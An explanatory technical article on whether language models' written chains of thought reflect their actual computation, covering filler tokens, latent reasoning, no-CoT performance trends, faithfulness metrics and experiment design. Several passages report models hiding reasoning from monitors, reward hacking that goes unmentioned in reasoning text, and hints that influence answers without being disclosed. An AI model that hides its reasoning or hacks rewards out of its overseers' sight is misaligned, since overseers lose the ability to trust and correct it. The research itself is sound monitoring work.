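The number of layers limits the serial compute of one forward pass. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 94 layers. Each token it writes is computed from the last layer's output and becomes part of the input to the first layer in the next pass. If the model writes *t* tokens before answering, up to 94 × (*t* + 1) layers can run in sequence, which is 9,494 for 100 tokens.

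William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out in 2024 what this adds in theory. Let *n* be the length of the input and *t*(*n*) the number of tokens the model writes before its answer. They proved that

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)).

The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in *t*(*n*) steps. The right side is the set that transformers can solve after writing *t*(*n*) tokens. One token per step is therefore enough for transformers to solve any problem the Turing machine can solve in that many steps. Transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve.

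The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, numerical precision that grows with log *n*, attention shared equally among the highest-scoring positions, and a small change to how the network rescales its activations. It shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

For example, suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone keeps swapping pairs of cups. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap only has to work out one swap at a time. If TC⁰ is smaller than the related class NC¹, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer of fixed depth can give the ball's final position immediately for every possible number of swaps.

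The theorem describes what happens as the number of swaps grows, so we can't use it to determine whether a model needs to write to answer a particular question. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes only 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and 94 layers may be enough for 10 rounds. The model might also have memorized the answer. If the conjecture is true, any fixed network must fail at some number of swaps, but researchers have to find that number by experiment.

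### Accuracy at different budgets

To measure how much a model gains from writing, a researcher can give it the same questions in three ways. It answers at once, it answers after a run of meaningless filler tokens such as dots, and it answers after reasoning with several different token limits, or budgets. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Text before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
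| None | 20% |
| 400 dots | 26% |
| Up to 100 tokens of reasoning | 40% |
| Up to 400 tokens of reasoning | 70% |
| Up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 80% |

The area under the budget curve summarises the reasoning results. If *aᵢ* is the accuracy at budget *bᵢ*, with *b*₀ = 0 for no text, one can define it as

area = (1/*b*ₖ) Σᵢ (*bᵢ* − *bᵢ*₋₁) × (*aᵢ* + *aᵢ*₋₁)/2,

where *b*ₖ is the largest budget. Here it is (100 × 30% + 300 × 55% + 600 × 75%) / 1,000 = 64.5%. Subtracting the 20% the model scores without text leaves an average gain of 44.5 percentage points. A model that scored 60%, 70%, 75% and 80% at the same budgets would have a larger area, 74.75%, but a gain of only 14.75 points, because it needed the text less.

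The area accounts for uneven spacing between budgets, unlike the plain average that Nwadike and colleagues use, but the largest budgets dominate it. In this example, the step from 400 to 1,000 tokens makes up 60% of the range, so a study should also report the individual scores.

The 6-point gain from dots shows that extra tokens help even when they contain no reasoning. The 44-point difference between 400 dots and 400 tokens of reasoning comes from what the text contains, the serial compute it allows, or both. The last 600 tokens add 10 points. A low score at a small budget is harder to interpret, because a model that is cut off mid-calculation may do worse than one instructed beforehand to be brief.

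### Filler tokens

Filler tokens give a model more positions at which to compute, but not more sequential steps. Because the tokens are fixed in advance, the model can process them all at once, and they carry no result from the last layer back to the first. In theory, filler should therefore help most with work that the model can do in parallel. For instance, a model can find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero by checking each group of three independently.

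The early results were mostly negative. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that filler text, in the form of rows of dots, did not improve their model's accuracy. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues found that filler could help with parallel tasks, but only if they had trained the model to use it. Goyal and colleagues reported a similar limit for special "pause" tokens the same year. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt found that recent frontier models could benefit from filler without such training.

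Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They switched off the models' reasoning mode and inserted a fixed filler sequence before each answer. They tried 17 kinds of filler, such as counting numbers, Fibonacci numbers and animal names. The models had three tasks of 1,000 problems each: multiplying four-digit numbers, evaluating expressions with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables assigned in a short program.

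Filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, but its effect depended on the model, the task and the prompt. Every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B count variables, but none helped it with nested arithmetic, which it almost always got wrong even without filler. On multiplication, the kinds that helped most when the prompt contained no worked examples lowered accuracy when it contained ten, and vice versa. The filler sequences were about equally long, so the amount of extra computation can't explain these differences.

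The researchers also looked inside Qwen3-235B. On the variable task, animal names helped much more than Fibonacci numbers. Patching the activations from the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, in roughly the first third of the layers, recovered over 90% of the difference. Probes also predicted the right answer better from the activations over the animal names than from those over the Fibonacci numbers. But on multiplication without examples, filler still helped when the researchers stopped it from drawing any information from the text before it, including the question, so the model can't have been working on the problem at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention.

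A gain from filler by itself is therefore weak evidence of hidden reasoning. Some models' accuracy without filler is better evidence. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the multiplication problems right when it had to answer immediately. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so the model is very unlikely to have memorised the answers.

In a further test, filler let Claude Opus 4.5 meet an extra arithmetic condition without becoming less accurate at its main task. The output showed no working for either. Baherwani and colleagues stress that the test was artificial, and they don't claim that filler would help a model get past a monitor in practice. They also tried to strengthen the effect by training Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning. The model developed strong preferences for certain fillers but gained no benefit that lasted into testing.

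### Two-step questions

In another test, a model must combine two facts without writing down the intermediate answer. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", it must identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. Both lookups have to take place in one forward pass, and the layers that identify Lennon must come before those that recall his wife. A correct answer is hard to interpret, however, because the training data may contain a sentence that connects Ono directly with the song.

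Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by inventing the facts. They trained models on statements, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 sets of facts, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, to teach the models the task. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 sets.

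All four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, learned the individual facts. They did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The models may have stored the facts in the wrong order across their layers. However, if each fact were equally likely to be in any layer, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy should have been around 50%. Training Llama's earlier layers on the first facts and its later layers on the second did not solve the problem, and neither did training its activations to represent the connecting person.

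The models could combine two facts without writing when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with one they had learned in their original training. For example, after training on the statement that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. It can't have memorised that answer, so this is good evidence of a two-step process. Interventions on Claude's activations support the same conclusion about how it names the capital of the state containing Dallas.

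Balesni and colleagues warn that familiar questions can make a model seem better at combining facts than it is, and that newly taught facts can make it seem worse. If a model fails to combine facts without writing out intermediate steps, the failure is therefore evidence about that model and how it learned the facts, not about what all transformers can do.

### How no-CoT performance has grown

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), used human working time to compare models. With colleagues, they gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, questions from 43 benchmarks and prevented them from writing any reasoning. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. One can write the curve they fitted as

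P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*))),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer. With *H* = 3 minutes and β = 1, a model would answer 73% of 90-second questions correctly and 27% of six-minute ones.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon doubled about every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). Ward and colleagues also measured a question's difficulty by the fewest tokens that OpenAI's older reasoning model o3-mini needed to solve it. GPT-5.5 could solve, without writing, questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens.

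A question that takes a person three minutes doesn't necessarily require three minutes' worth of reasoning. Some of the questions tested recall, and a model may remember something that a person has to work out. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the human times for some benchmarks, but Ward and colleagues found a similar trend when they used only questions with measured human times. A reasoning model might also do better with a different prompt, since forcing it to answer at once is unlike its training.

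The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since found a much larger increase. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on its tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. At the rate Ward and colleagues measured, an increase of that size would take about 2.8 years. They had projected about 25 minutes for 2030, on their broader set of tasks. The two results aren't directly comparable, because AISI used only maths problems and both of its times are estimates, but a jump from six to 40 minutes on one test is hard to explain by the choice of questions.

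Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a November study by OpenAI, connect no-CoT performance to two things: the quality of a model's original training, or pretraining, and the design of the network. They measure quality by perplexity, which is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to the *i*-th token of a text and *N* is the number of tokens. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower is better. The study found that models with lower perplexity reasoned better without text, and that some changes to the design helped too.

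In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that lower perplexity consistently brings better performance without chain of thought, and that all leading developers should publish the relationship for their own models. This link makes sense because a model has only one forward pass to predict each token. To predict the number after "which comes to" in a document, it has to do the calculation internally. But the relationship doesn't show how the models improved. A model with lower perplexity may perform more steps in each pass, but it may also know more facts and so need fewer steps. Testing models on new problems with invented facts would help separate these explanations.

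### Control over the reasoning text

A reader can also learn less from stated reasoning if the model can control what goes into it. If a model can leave a step out of the text and still carry it out internally, the step's absence is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, tests whether models can control their reasoning text. The test combines questions from existing benchmarks with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word. The share of reasoning texts that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 models. The texts often included a remark that they were breaking the instruction, but the violations continued. Telling the models that someone was monitoring the text raised this share only slightly.

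The models had much more control over their final answers. In a study carried out with OpenAI, Lee, He and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in 61.9% of its final answers but only 2.7% of its reasoning texts. Length could explain some of this gap, since a longer text offers more chances to break the instruction. If every sentence had the same independent chance of breaking it, reasoning texts about 7.5 times as long as the answers would produce these two figures. But length can't be the whole explanation if the models noticed their mistakes and kept making them.

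Length may also explain why scores fell when models reasoned for longer, since each sentence adds a small chance of error, as each move does in a long puzzle.

Larger models scored somewhat higher. Reinforcement learning on maths lowered the score of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model by more than a factor of ten. In November, however, Pachocki and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase control. The results are compatible, because the March finding on OLMo came from a single small model and the November finding is about what such training can do. Together they suggest that the effect depends on what the training rewards.

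Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives a more direct example. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which the reasoning text affected the reward. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by a relative 26%, while words related to hacking in its reasoning text fell by 61%. In a similar run where the text didn't affect the reward, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout.

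This is evidence that rewarding the text can make it less informative without improving the behaviour. But it comes from one small run, and the model was responding to a reward instead of following an instruction, so the run doesn't measure the same ability. OpenAI cites the risk of such changes as a reason not to train directly on its frontier models' chains of thought.

凤凰网科技 reports that by December, AISI's tests showed recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving content out of their reasoning when told to. They still had trouble keeping this up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Newer models have also not always improved on older ones. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any newer model as of October 2026, but nobody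 noticed at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report on its tests, AISI concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than it expected. The March results were more reassuring, although OpenAI warned at the time that it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low. For anyone judging a claim about reasoning, the trends in control and no-CoT performance matter most in combination. A model with good control over its text but poor no-CoT performance still has to write something down to solve a hard problem, but as no-CoT performance improves, fewer problems require writing.

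### Models that reason in vectors

Some models can perform long serial computations without putting the intermediate results into words. In 2024, Hao and colleagues trained a model to use its last hidden state, a vector of numbers, as its next input. Like writing a token, this gives the model another pass through its layers, but it carries forward much more information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers.

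Their results with GPT-2 on school maths problems fit the distinction between serial and parallel computation. The model got 16.5% right with no text and 16.4% with pause tokens, which add only parallel computation. It got 34.1% with vectors and 42.9% with a written chain of thought, so vectors provided much, but not all, of the benefit of writing.

Looped transformers, the recurrent-depth design mentioned earlier, also add serial compute without writing text. Running a block of 10 layers eight times gives 80 layers in sequence, with the parameters of 10. If the number of repetitions is fixed, the depth of each pass is fixed too, so Merrill and Sabharwal's limit still applies. It may not apply if the model can repeat the block more times on longer problems.

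GPT-6 Astra's reported use of this design might help explain its results without written working. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers say the model seems to do less of its reasoning in visible text. But looping doesn't prevent a model from writing a full chain of thought, and Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, leaves open whether the design has anything to do with hidden reasoning. Better pretraining could also have improved Astra's performance without a chain of thought. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could compare versions of the model with the same perplexity but different numbers of loops.

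Models that use loops or vector steps can carry out a long serial computation without writing any text, so a study of their performance without chain of thought should also report the number of loops or steps. A score of 80% after 50 vector steps is evidence of a different ability from a score of 80% after a single ordinary pass.

Researchers can partly read the intermediate states. In one of Hao and colleagues' problems, the model has to work out how far someone runs in a week by doing three 60-metre sprints three times. The tokens that the model's first vector made most likely included 180 and 9, the results of 3 × 60 and 3 × 3. Either number is a sensible first step towards the answer, 540. Fang and Marks used the logit lens to reconstruct the reasoning of a model they had trained to reason in a cipher.

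These methods work best when a state resembles a word or number in the model's vocabulary. A state may instead combine several possibilities, as it seems to with the 180 and the 9, or represent something that no single token expresses. It may also contain information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used the 180, a researcher could replace the part of the vector that represents it with the corresponding part from a problem where the first step gives 200. If the model multiplies this number by three, its answer should change from 540 to 600.

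## Combining the three kinds of evidence in one study

A study can measure answers, text and activations and still let researchers interpret any result to suit themselves. If editing the text changes the answer, they can say that the model reasons in words, and if it doesn't, that the model reasons internally. To prevent this, they can write down beforehand which result would favour which explanation. Wang, who thinks that reasoning takes place mainly in the hidden states, proposes a design whose results could count against that view.

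### Three hypotheses and six conditions

Wang uses *S* for the meaning of the stated reasoning, *Z* for the path of the hidden states that carry intermediate results, and *B* for the budget of extra computation. Each hypothesis makes a different one the main carrier of reasoning:

- **H1, internal states:** Altering *Z* should affect answers most, and the model should often settle on an answer before the text reaches it.
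- **H2, stated reasoning:** Altering *S* should affect answers most, and the model should settle on an answer as the text reaches it.
- **H0, computation:** Extra computation should produce most of the improvement, whatever form it takes.

Testing them takes six conditions. The accuracies in this table are invented:

| Condition | What the researcher does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Leaves the model alone | 60% |
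| Text change | Improves a relevant step in the text | 68% |
| Text control | Adds equally long text without the relevant content | 61% |
| Internal change | Alters the activations thought to carry the intermediate result | 75% |
| Internal control | Makes an equally large change to unrelated activations | 61% |
| Extra computation | Gives the model more budget and changes nothing else | 64% |

Here the text change gains 7 percentage points over its control, the internal change 14 over its own, and extra computation 4 over the baseline. This pattern favours H1. If the first two gains were swapped, the result would favour H2. If extra computation alone had reached 74%, it would have recovered most of both gains, which would favour H0.

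Leaving out a condition means that one of the hypotheses isn't properly tested. Without the text control, a supporter of H0 can attribute the 68% to the longer text. Without the internal control, any effect of altering the activations might come from disturbing the network. Without the extra computation, the study doesn't test H0. Wang also asks for a measure of when the model's answer becomes fixed, because accuracy alone may not separate H1 from H2.

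The conditions must also cost the same amount of computation. Wang adds up the cost in a ledger:

*B*_eq = α_dec *N*_dec + α_kv *N*_kv + α_hook *N*_hook + α_ver *N*_ver + α_tool *N*_tool + α_br *N*_br.

The *N* terms are, in order, the numbers of tokens written, operations on the model's stored record of earlier tokens, changes made to activations, calls to a verifier, calls to other tools, and extra search branches. Each α is the amount of resources used per item counted, measured in a common unit.

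### Results on four benchmarks

Wang represented each hypothesis by a family of methods. The text family included ordinary chains of thought and structured notes. The internal family consisted of several ways of steering the activations. The compute family included majority voting over several attempts and searching through possible solutions. For each budget, Wang picked the best method in each family on one set of problems, then ran the chosen methods once on a separate test set.

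The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. Wang assigned each benchmark to a hypothesis beforehand, and the expected family won for all three models:

| Benchmark | Expected winner | Actual winner | Lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Platinum (school maths) | Internal | Internal | 1.9 points |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | Text | Text | 2.3 points |
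| MATH, 500 problems (competition maths) | Compute | Compute | 3.4 points |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | None | Split | 0.6 points |

These benchmarks differ in subject as well as setup, so Wang also generated four types of problem and presented each in four ways. An arithmetic problem, for example, could let the model track the carries in its hidden states or require it to write them down for a program to check. The winners followed the same pattern as on the benchmarks, with leads of 2.4, 2.1 and 3.2 points and a split at 0.5.

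Wang also altered the states that seemed to carry the intermediate results, because a better result on a benchmark doesn't show that the model normally reasons that way. On GSM8K-Platinum, ablating these states lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, and patching the correct states into failed attempts raised it by 6.3. On HotpotQA, ablation lowered accuracy by 5.0 points and patching raised it by 2.7.

The most direct comparison is between damaging the text while preserving the states and damaging the states while preserving the text. Averaged over the three models, damaging the text lowered scores by 2.0 points on GSM8K-Platinum and 6.3 on HotpotQA. Wang's summary figures imply that damaging the states lowered them by about 6.9 and 4.4 points, respectively. The states therefore mattered more on GSM8K-Platinum and the text on HotpotQA.

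### Small margins and built-in advantages

Wang gives no error bars for these figures. At an accuracy of 57%, roughly what Qwen3-8B reached on MATH, a score on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a 3.4-point lead on one model could easily be chance. All three models produced the same winner, which makes chance less likely, but they answered the same questions, so their results are not fully independent.

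The setup nearly guarantees the HotpotQA result. Wang made the written plan control what the system retrieves, so a model with a damaged plan may never see the passages it needs. The experiment confirms that text matters when the task can't be done without it. On MATH, the setup likewise provided the tools of the compute family, namely search and a verifier to rank the attempts.

The families also overlap, because majority voting usually means writing several chains of thought and comparing their answers. Better results from that method therefore support using more text as much as using more computation. Wang chose all the candidates, and a stronger text method could have reversed the 1.9-point lead.

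Wang doesn't give the values of the ledger's weights, which can determine which methods count as using equal computation. Suppose a steering method writes 100 tokens and alters activations 100 times. If an alteration counts as half a token, the fair comparison is with a text method that writes 150 tokens. If it counts as a full token, the text method may write 200. The ledger also counts total computation without measuring how much of it is serial. Five separate attempts of 100 tokens can use about as much computation as one chain of 500, but only the chain lets a late step build on 400 earlier tokens.

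The winning budgets were only 1.25 to 2.25 times what answering directly required. This is a narrow range for comparing written reasoning with anything else, and it provides little evidence about reasoning models that write thousands of tokens.

The ablation figures are hard to interpret because Wang describes the 8.6 and 6.3 points as differences from matched controls, but an appendix lists a separate "sham gap" of only 3.0 to 4.1 points on GSM8K-Platinum. If this gap is the difference between the targeted change and the strongest control, more than half of the 8.6 points came from disturbing the network rather than from removing the intermediate result.

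GSM8K-Platinum remains the best evidence for H1 among the four benchmarks, because its setup did not guarantee that hidden-state methods would outperform text methods. If the text methods had done better, the result would have been evidence against Wang's view. The support is modest and comes from one kind of problem.

### Which evidence to look at first

Wang concludes that researchers should study hidden states by default and treat reasoning in text as a special case that they have to demonstrate. This default helps in studies of what produced an answer, because every answer passes through the hidden states and some answers don't depend on the text.

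In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) used the expert labels from FaithCoT-Bench, which mark chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Among Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers, a probe on the activations distinguished faithful from unfaithful chains with an AUROC of 67%, while none of the automatic measures based on the text or on the effect of changing it did detectably better than guessing. A language model that read the chains also did better than guessing, but its scores were almost unrelated to the probe's, and combining the two improved detection slightly. The probe had therefore detected information that the language model's scores did not capture.

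But the probe didn't work on Llama's correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B showed a reliable signal for correct answers but not for wrong ones. Anyone using such probes would have to train and check one for each model and situation.

More people can examine written traces than activations, which is one reason Nwadike and colleagues prefer the traces. Readers also often need to know whether an argument is valid, which no study of activations can settle. Hidden states are the better starting point for a claim about causes, and the text is better for a claim about validity. A general default is useful mainly when someone has to choose between them without a stated claim.

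### Testing the tests of faithfulness

Combining evidence is harder when two measures of the same property disagree. To find out which to trust, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, a 2022 paper, proposed scoring a measure by its diagnosticity, or how often it rates the more faithful of two explanations higher.

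Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such pairs by changing what a model believes. In one version of the model, Berlin is the capital of France, and in the other, London is. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both should answer no, but for different reasons. "Berlin is the capital" is then faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. For *N* pairs, the diagnosticity of a measure *F* is

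*D* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1[*F*(faithfulᵢ) > *F*(unfaithfulᵢ)],

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Guessing gives 50%.

They tested seven measures on fact checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that need several facts. The table shows the results of five measures on two of the tasks:

| Measure | Facts, Qwen2.5-7B | Facts, Gemma-2-9B | Counting, Qwen2.5-7B | Counting, Gemma-2-9B |
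|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | 75.2% | 41.6% | 46.8% | 28.6% |
| Replace it with filler | 82.4% | 28.0% | 43.2% | 26.6% |
| Insert a mistake | 49.3% | 40.5% | 57.9% | 41.7% |
| Paraphrase it | 56.1% | 56.3% | 60.9% | 58.1% |
| Compare which words of the question affect the text and the answer | 55.9% | 59.8% | 53.9% | 50.6% |

No measure did significantly better than 50% on every task with both models. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring above 50% in all eight comparisons, though significantly so in only five. On the questions that need several facts, no measure did significantly better than guessing. Replacing the text with filler was the best measure of facts for one model and the worst for the other, so the conclusions of a study that used it on a single model could depend heavily on which model was chosen.

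The poor record is partly due to the scoring. Ties count as failures, and measures that return only "faithful" or "unfaithful" often give both explanations in a pair the same label. Scored this way, the filler test got 0.8% on facts for Qwen. It got 82.4% when Zaman and Srivastava used the size of the change in probability instead. The low score therefore comes mostly from ties rather than from rating unfaithful explanations higher.

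It is also uncertain whether the model's beliefs changed as intended. In the main experiments, the researchers put the new facts in the prompt and supplied the explanations themselves. They checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one in the pair. It nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but it did so for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, so the analogy labels may be wrong. An explanation can also match what the model believes without affecting its answer, because the model can answer from the fact in the prompt. In that case, a measure of causal dependence would correctly show little difference between the two explanations.

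### Why the measures disagree

The most striking disagreement is a measure that points the wrong way. FaithCoT-Bench includes a score for how much the answer depends on each of the *T* steps in a chain:

score = (1/*T*) Σᵢ |*P*(answer | full chain) − *P*(answer | chain without step *i*)|.

A faithful chain should score higher than an unfaithful one. When Angdembay and colleagues compared the scores with the expert labels, however, the AUROC was 34.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Among correct answers, faithful chains averaged 0.230, while chains the experts thought had been made up to justify an answer averaged 0.405.

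Their explanation is that a model that can solve the problem can work out a missing step itself, so removing one changes little, while a model that can't solve it has only the text to rely on. The score may still be a good measure of dependence, but dependence isn't necessarily what the experts mean by faithfulness.

The experts' labels are also an imperfect standard. The experts judged only the text, so it is unsurprising that a language model reading the same text agreed with them best, with an AUROC of 78.2%. Predicting the labels only from whether the answer was wrong gave 69.6%, higher than any of the automatic measures. The labels have also changed between versions. In the release that Angdembay and colleagues used, 69% of the unfaithful chains ended in wrong answers, compared with about 52% by the figures in the original paper. For a time, the documentation also had the codes for correct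 and wrong answers swapped.

Another approach avoids human labels. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, describes tasks whose output shows which intermediate computations must have taken place. Labels based on this output are more reliable than human labels, but they are available only for tasks of this kind.

If the measures all tracked one property, training a model to do better on one should improve the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three small models and two sets of questions. They had each model write several chains of thought per question, then trained it towards the chains that scored best on one measure. Among the four measures that alter the text, training on one measure improved another in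 45 of 72 comparisons on one question set and 51 of 72 on the other. If the measures were unrelated, about half the comparisons would show an improvement by chance.

Training towards a measure that makes the model unlearn single steps worked more consistently. Scores improved in 24 of 30 comparisons on one set and 23 of 25 on the other. These comparisons covered the four measures that alter the text and a fifth that compares the words of the question that affect the text with those that affect the answer. The measures are therefore related but not interchangeable. We should expect some conflict, because a model scores better by changing its answer when a test inserts a mistake, but by keeping its answer when a test paraphrases the text.

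Disclosure rates also depend on the scoring method, as the hint tests showed. Young (2026) scored the same texts in three ways in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* and got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. For the hint that cites a professor, the more lenient of two methods found disclosure in 883 texts where the stricter one found none, and the reverse happened only twice, which is a less even split than random errors would produce.

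A single measure can also combine written reasoning and internal computation. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies concepts that are active both when the model writes its reasoning and when it predicts the answer directly. It then removes those concepts from the direct prediction and measures how far the answer's probability falls. However, it uses only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, which excludes the questions where the text is most likely to matter.

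Because no measure can replace the others, researchers should report the result of each one separately and state what evidence would contradict their claim.

### A worked case

Suppose a researcher believes that an open-weight model solves three-step word problems by working out the totals it writes down. All the numbers in this example are invented. One problem reads: a school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils, gives away 30 pencils and divides the rest equally among 3 classes. How many does each class get? The model writes

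6 × 24 = 144
144 − 30 = 114
114 / 3 = 38.

The researcher generates 500 new problems like this one and sets the thresholds before running anything:

| Test | Result needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | At least 90% correct | 460 of 500 (92%) |
| Step validity | All steps valid in at least 90% of correct solutions | 437 of 460 (95%) |
| New names and numbers | Accuracy falls by at most 5 points | 90% correct |
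| An irrelevant fact added | Accuracy falls by at most 5 points | 78% correct |
| An unrelated paragraph of equal length before the answer | At most 30% correct | 18% correct |
| Text edits | Predicted answer in at least 70% of runs, and at most 5% with a harmless edit | 62% and 2% |
| Hints | At least 80% of the influence disclosed | 15 of 60 cases (25%) |
| Probe for the answer's last digit, before any writing | At most 25% correct (10% for guessing) | 18% |
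| Patching a written total | Predicted answer in at least 50% of runs, and at most 10% with a sham patch | 55% and 5% |

The model's answers and steps pass the checks. Its answers also pass when the problems use new names and numbers, so it is unlikely to have memorised them. Adding an irrelevant fact lowers its score by 14 points, so the researcher has to limit the claim to problems without irrelevant information.

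The unrelated paragraph tests whether extra computation is enough. The model writes it token by token, so it gets about as much serial compute as when it writes a solution. It answers only 18% of problems correctly, compared with 15% when it answers immediately. Most of the gain from writing a solution therefore seems to come from its relevant content, although writing about something else may also distract the model.

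For the text edits, the researcher picks 400 of the solutions at random, including wrong ones, and changes the first total. In the pencil problem, 144 becomes 150. The remaining steps then give 120 and 40, so a model that relies on the text should answer 40. The harmless edit turns the pencils into crayons. When the total is changed, the model gives the predicted answer in 248 runs, keeps its original answer in 112 runs and gives some other answer in the remaining 40 runs.

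The 62% result misses the threshold. But in 72 of the 112 runs with an unchanged answer, the model explicitly corrected the mistake. Excluding those runs would raise the rate to 248 / 328, or 76%, which passes. If the researcher planned beforehand to exclude explicit corrections, they can report 76% as the main result. Otherwise the main result is 62%, and the 76% is a reason to run a new test that excludes them. In either case, the 60-point difference from the harmless edit is good evidence that the written total often affects the answer.

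The hint is a wrong answer that the prompt attributes to a teacher. It changes the model's answer to the suggested one in 60 of the 500 problems. Few of these changes are likely to be due to chance, because the problems are open-ended. The written reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of the 60 cases, so in the other 45 a reader would have seen a calculation but not the reason for its result.

The probe finds little sign of the answer before the model starts writing. This is weak evidence by itself, since a probe can miss information that is there, but the model's 15% accuracy without writing is consistent with it. The researcher then leaves 144 in the text and replaces the activations at that position with those from a run where the model had written 150. Across problems, the model gives the answer that matches the replacement total 55% of the time. In this problem, that answer is 40. The written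 total therefore seems to affect the answer through these activations. The patch doesn't show how the network multiplied 6 by 24.

The researcher has good evidence that, on problems without distractions, the model usually uses the totals it writes to find the answer. This supports part of the original belief, but the results with hints contradict the stronger claim that the text is a complete account of how the model reached its answer.

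### Reading the results together

Averages can hide which results occur together. The 400 edited solutions might divide as follows:

| | Answer followed the edit | Answer did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| All original steps valid | 224 | 126 |
| At least one step invalid | 24 | 26 |

The answer didn't follow the edit in 126 of the 350 valid solutions (36%). In some of these the model explicitly corrected the edit, but in others it may have taken the answer from somewhere else. Such a solution is still a correct argument that a student could learn from, but it is poor evidence of what the model did.

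The 24 invalid solutions that followed the edit are the opposite case. Suppose the model had written 144 − 30 = 117 and answered 39. If changing 117 to 120 makes it answer 40, the wrong step probably caused the wrong answer, and correcting the 117 to 114 should help. An invalid step can also lead to a right answer. A model might write 6 × 25 = 144 and then answer 38, and that answer may still depend on the 144.

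The result of one edited run can change by chance, so a researcher needs several runs with and without the edit to sort an individual solution into one of these groups. The table below applies when the researcher has done these runs and the matched controls had little effect.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it permits | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid steps, answer follows edits | The model used at least part of a correct written argument | Whether other influences are missing from the text |
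| Right answer, valid steps, answer ignores edits | The argument is correct | Where the answer came from: memory, internal computation or the question read again |
| Wrong answer, invalid step, answer follows edits | The written mistake helped to cause the wrong answer | Why the model made the mistake |
| Right answer, invalid step, answer follows edits | The text affected the answer, but not as a valid argument | Whether a later error cancelled the first, or the text stores a result that it explains wrongly |
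| Right answer, invalid step, answer ignores edits | Neither the argument nor its influence has support | Whether the model has a method at all |
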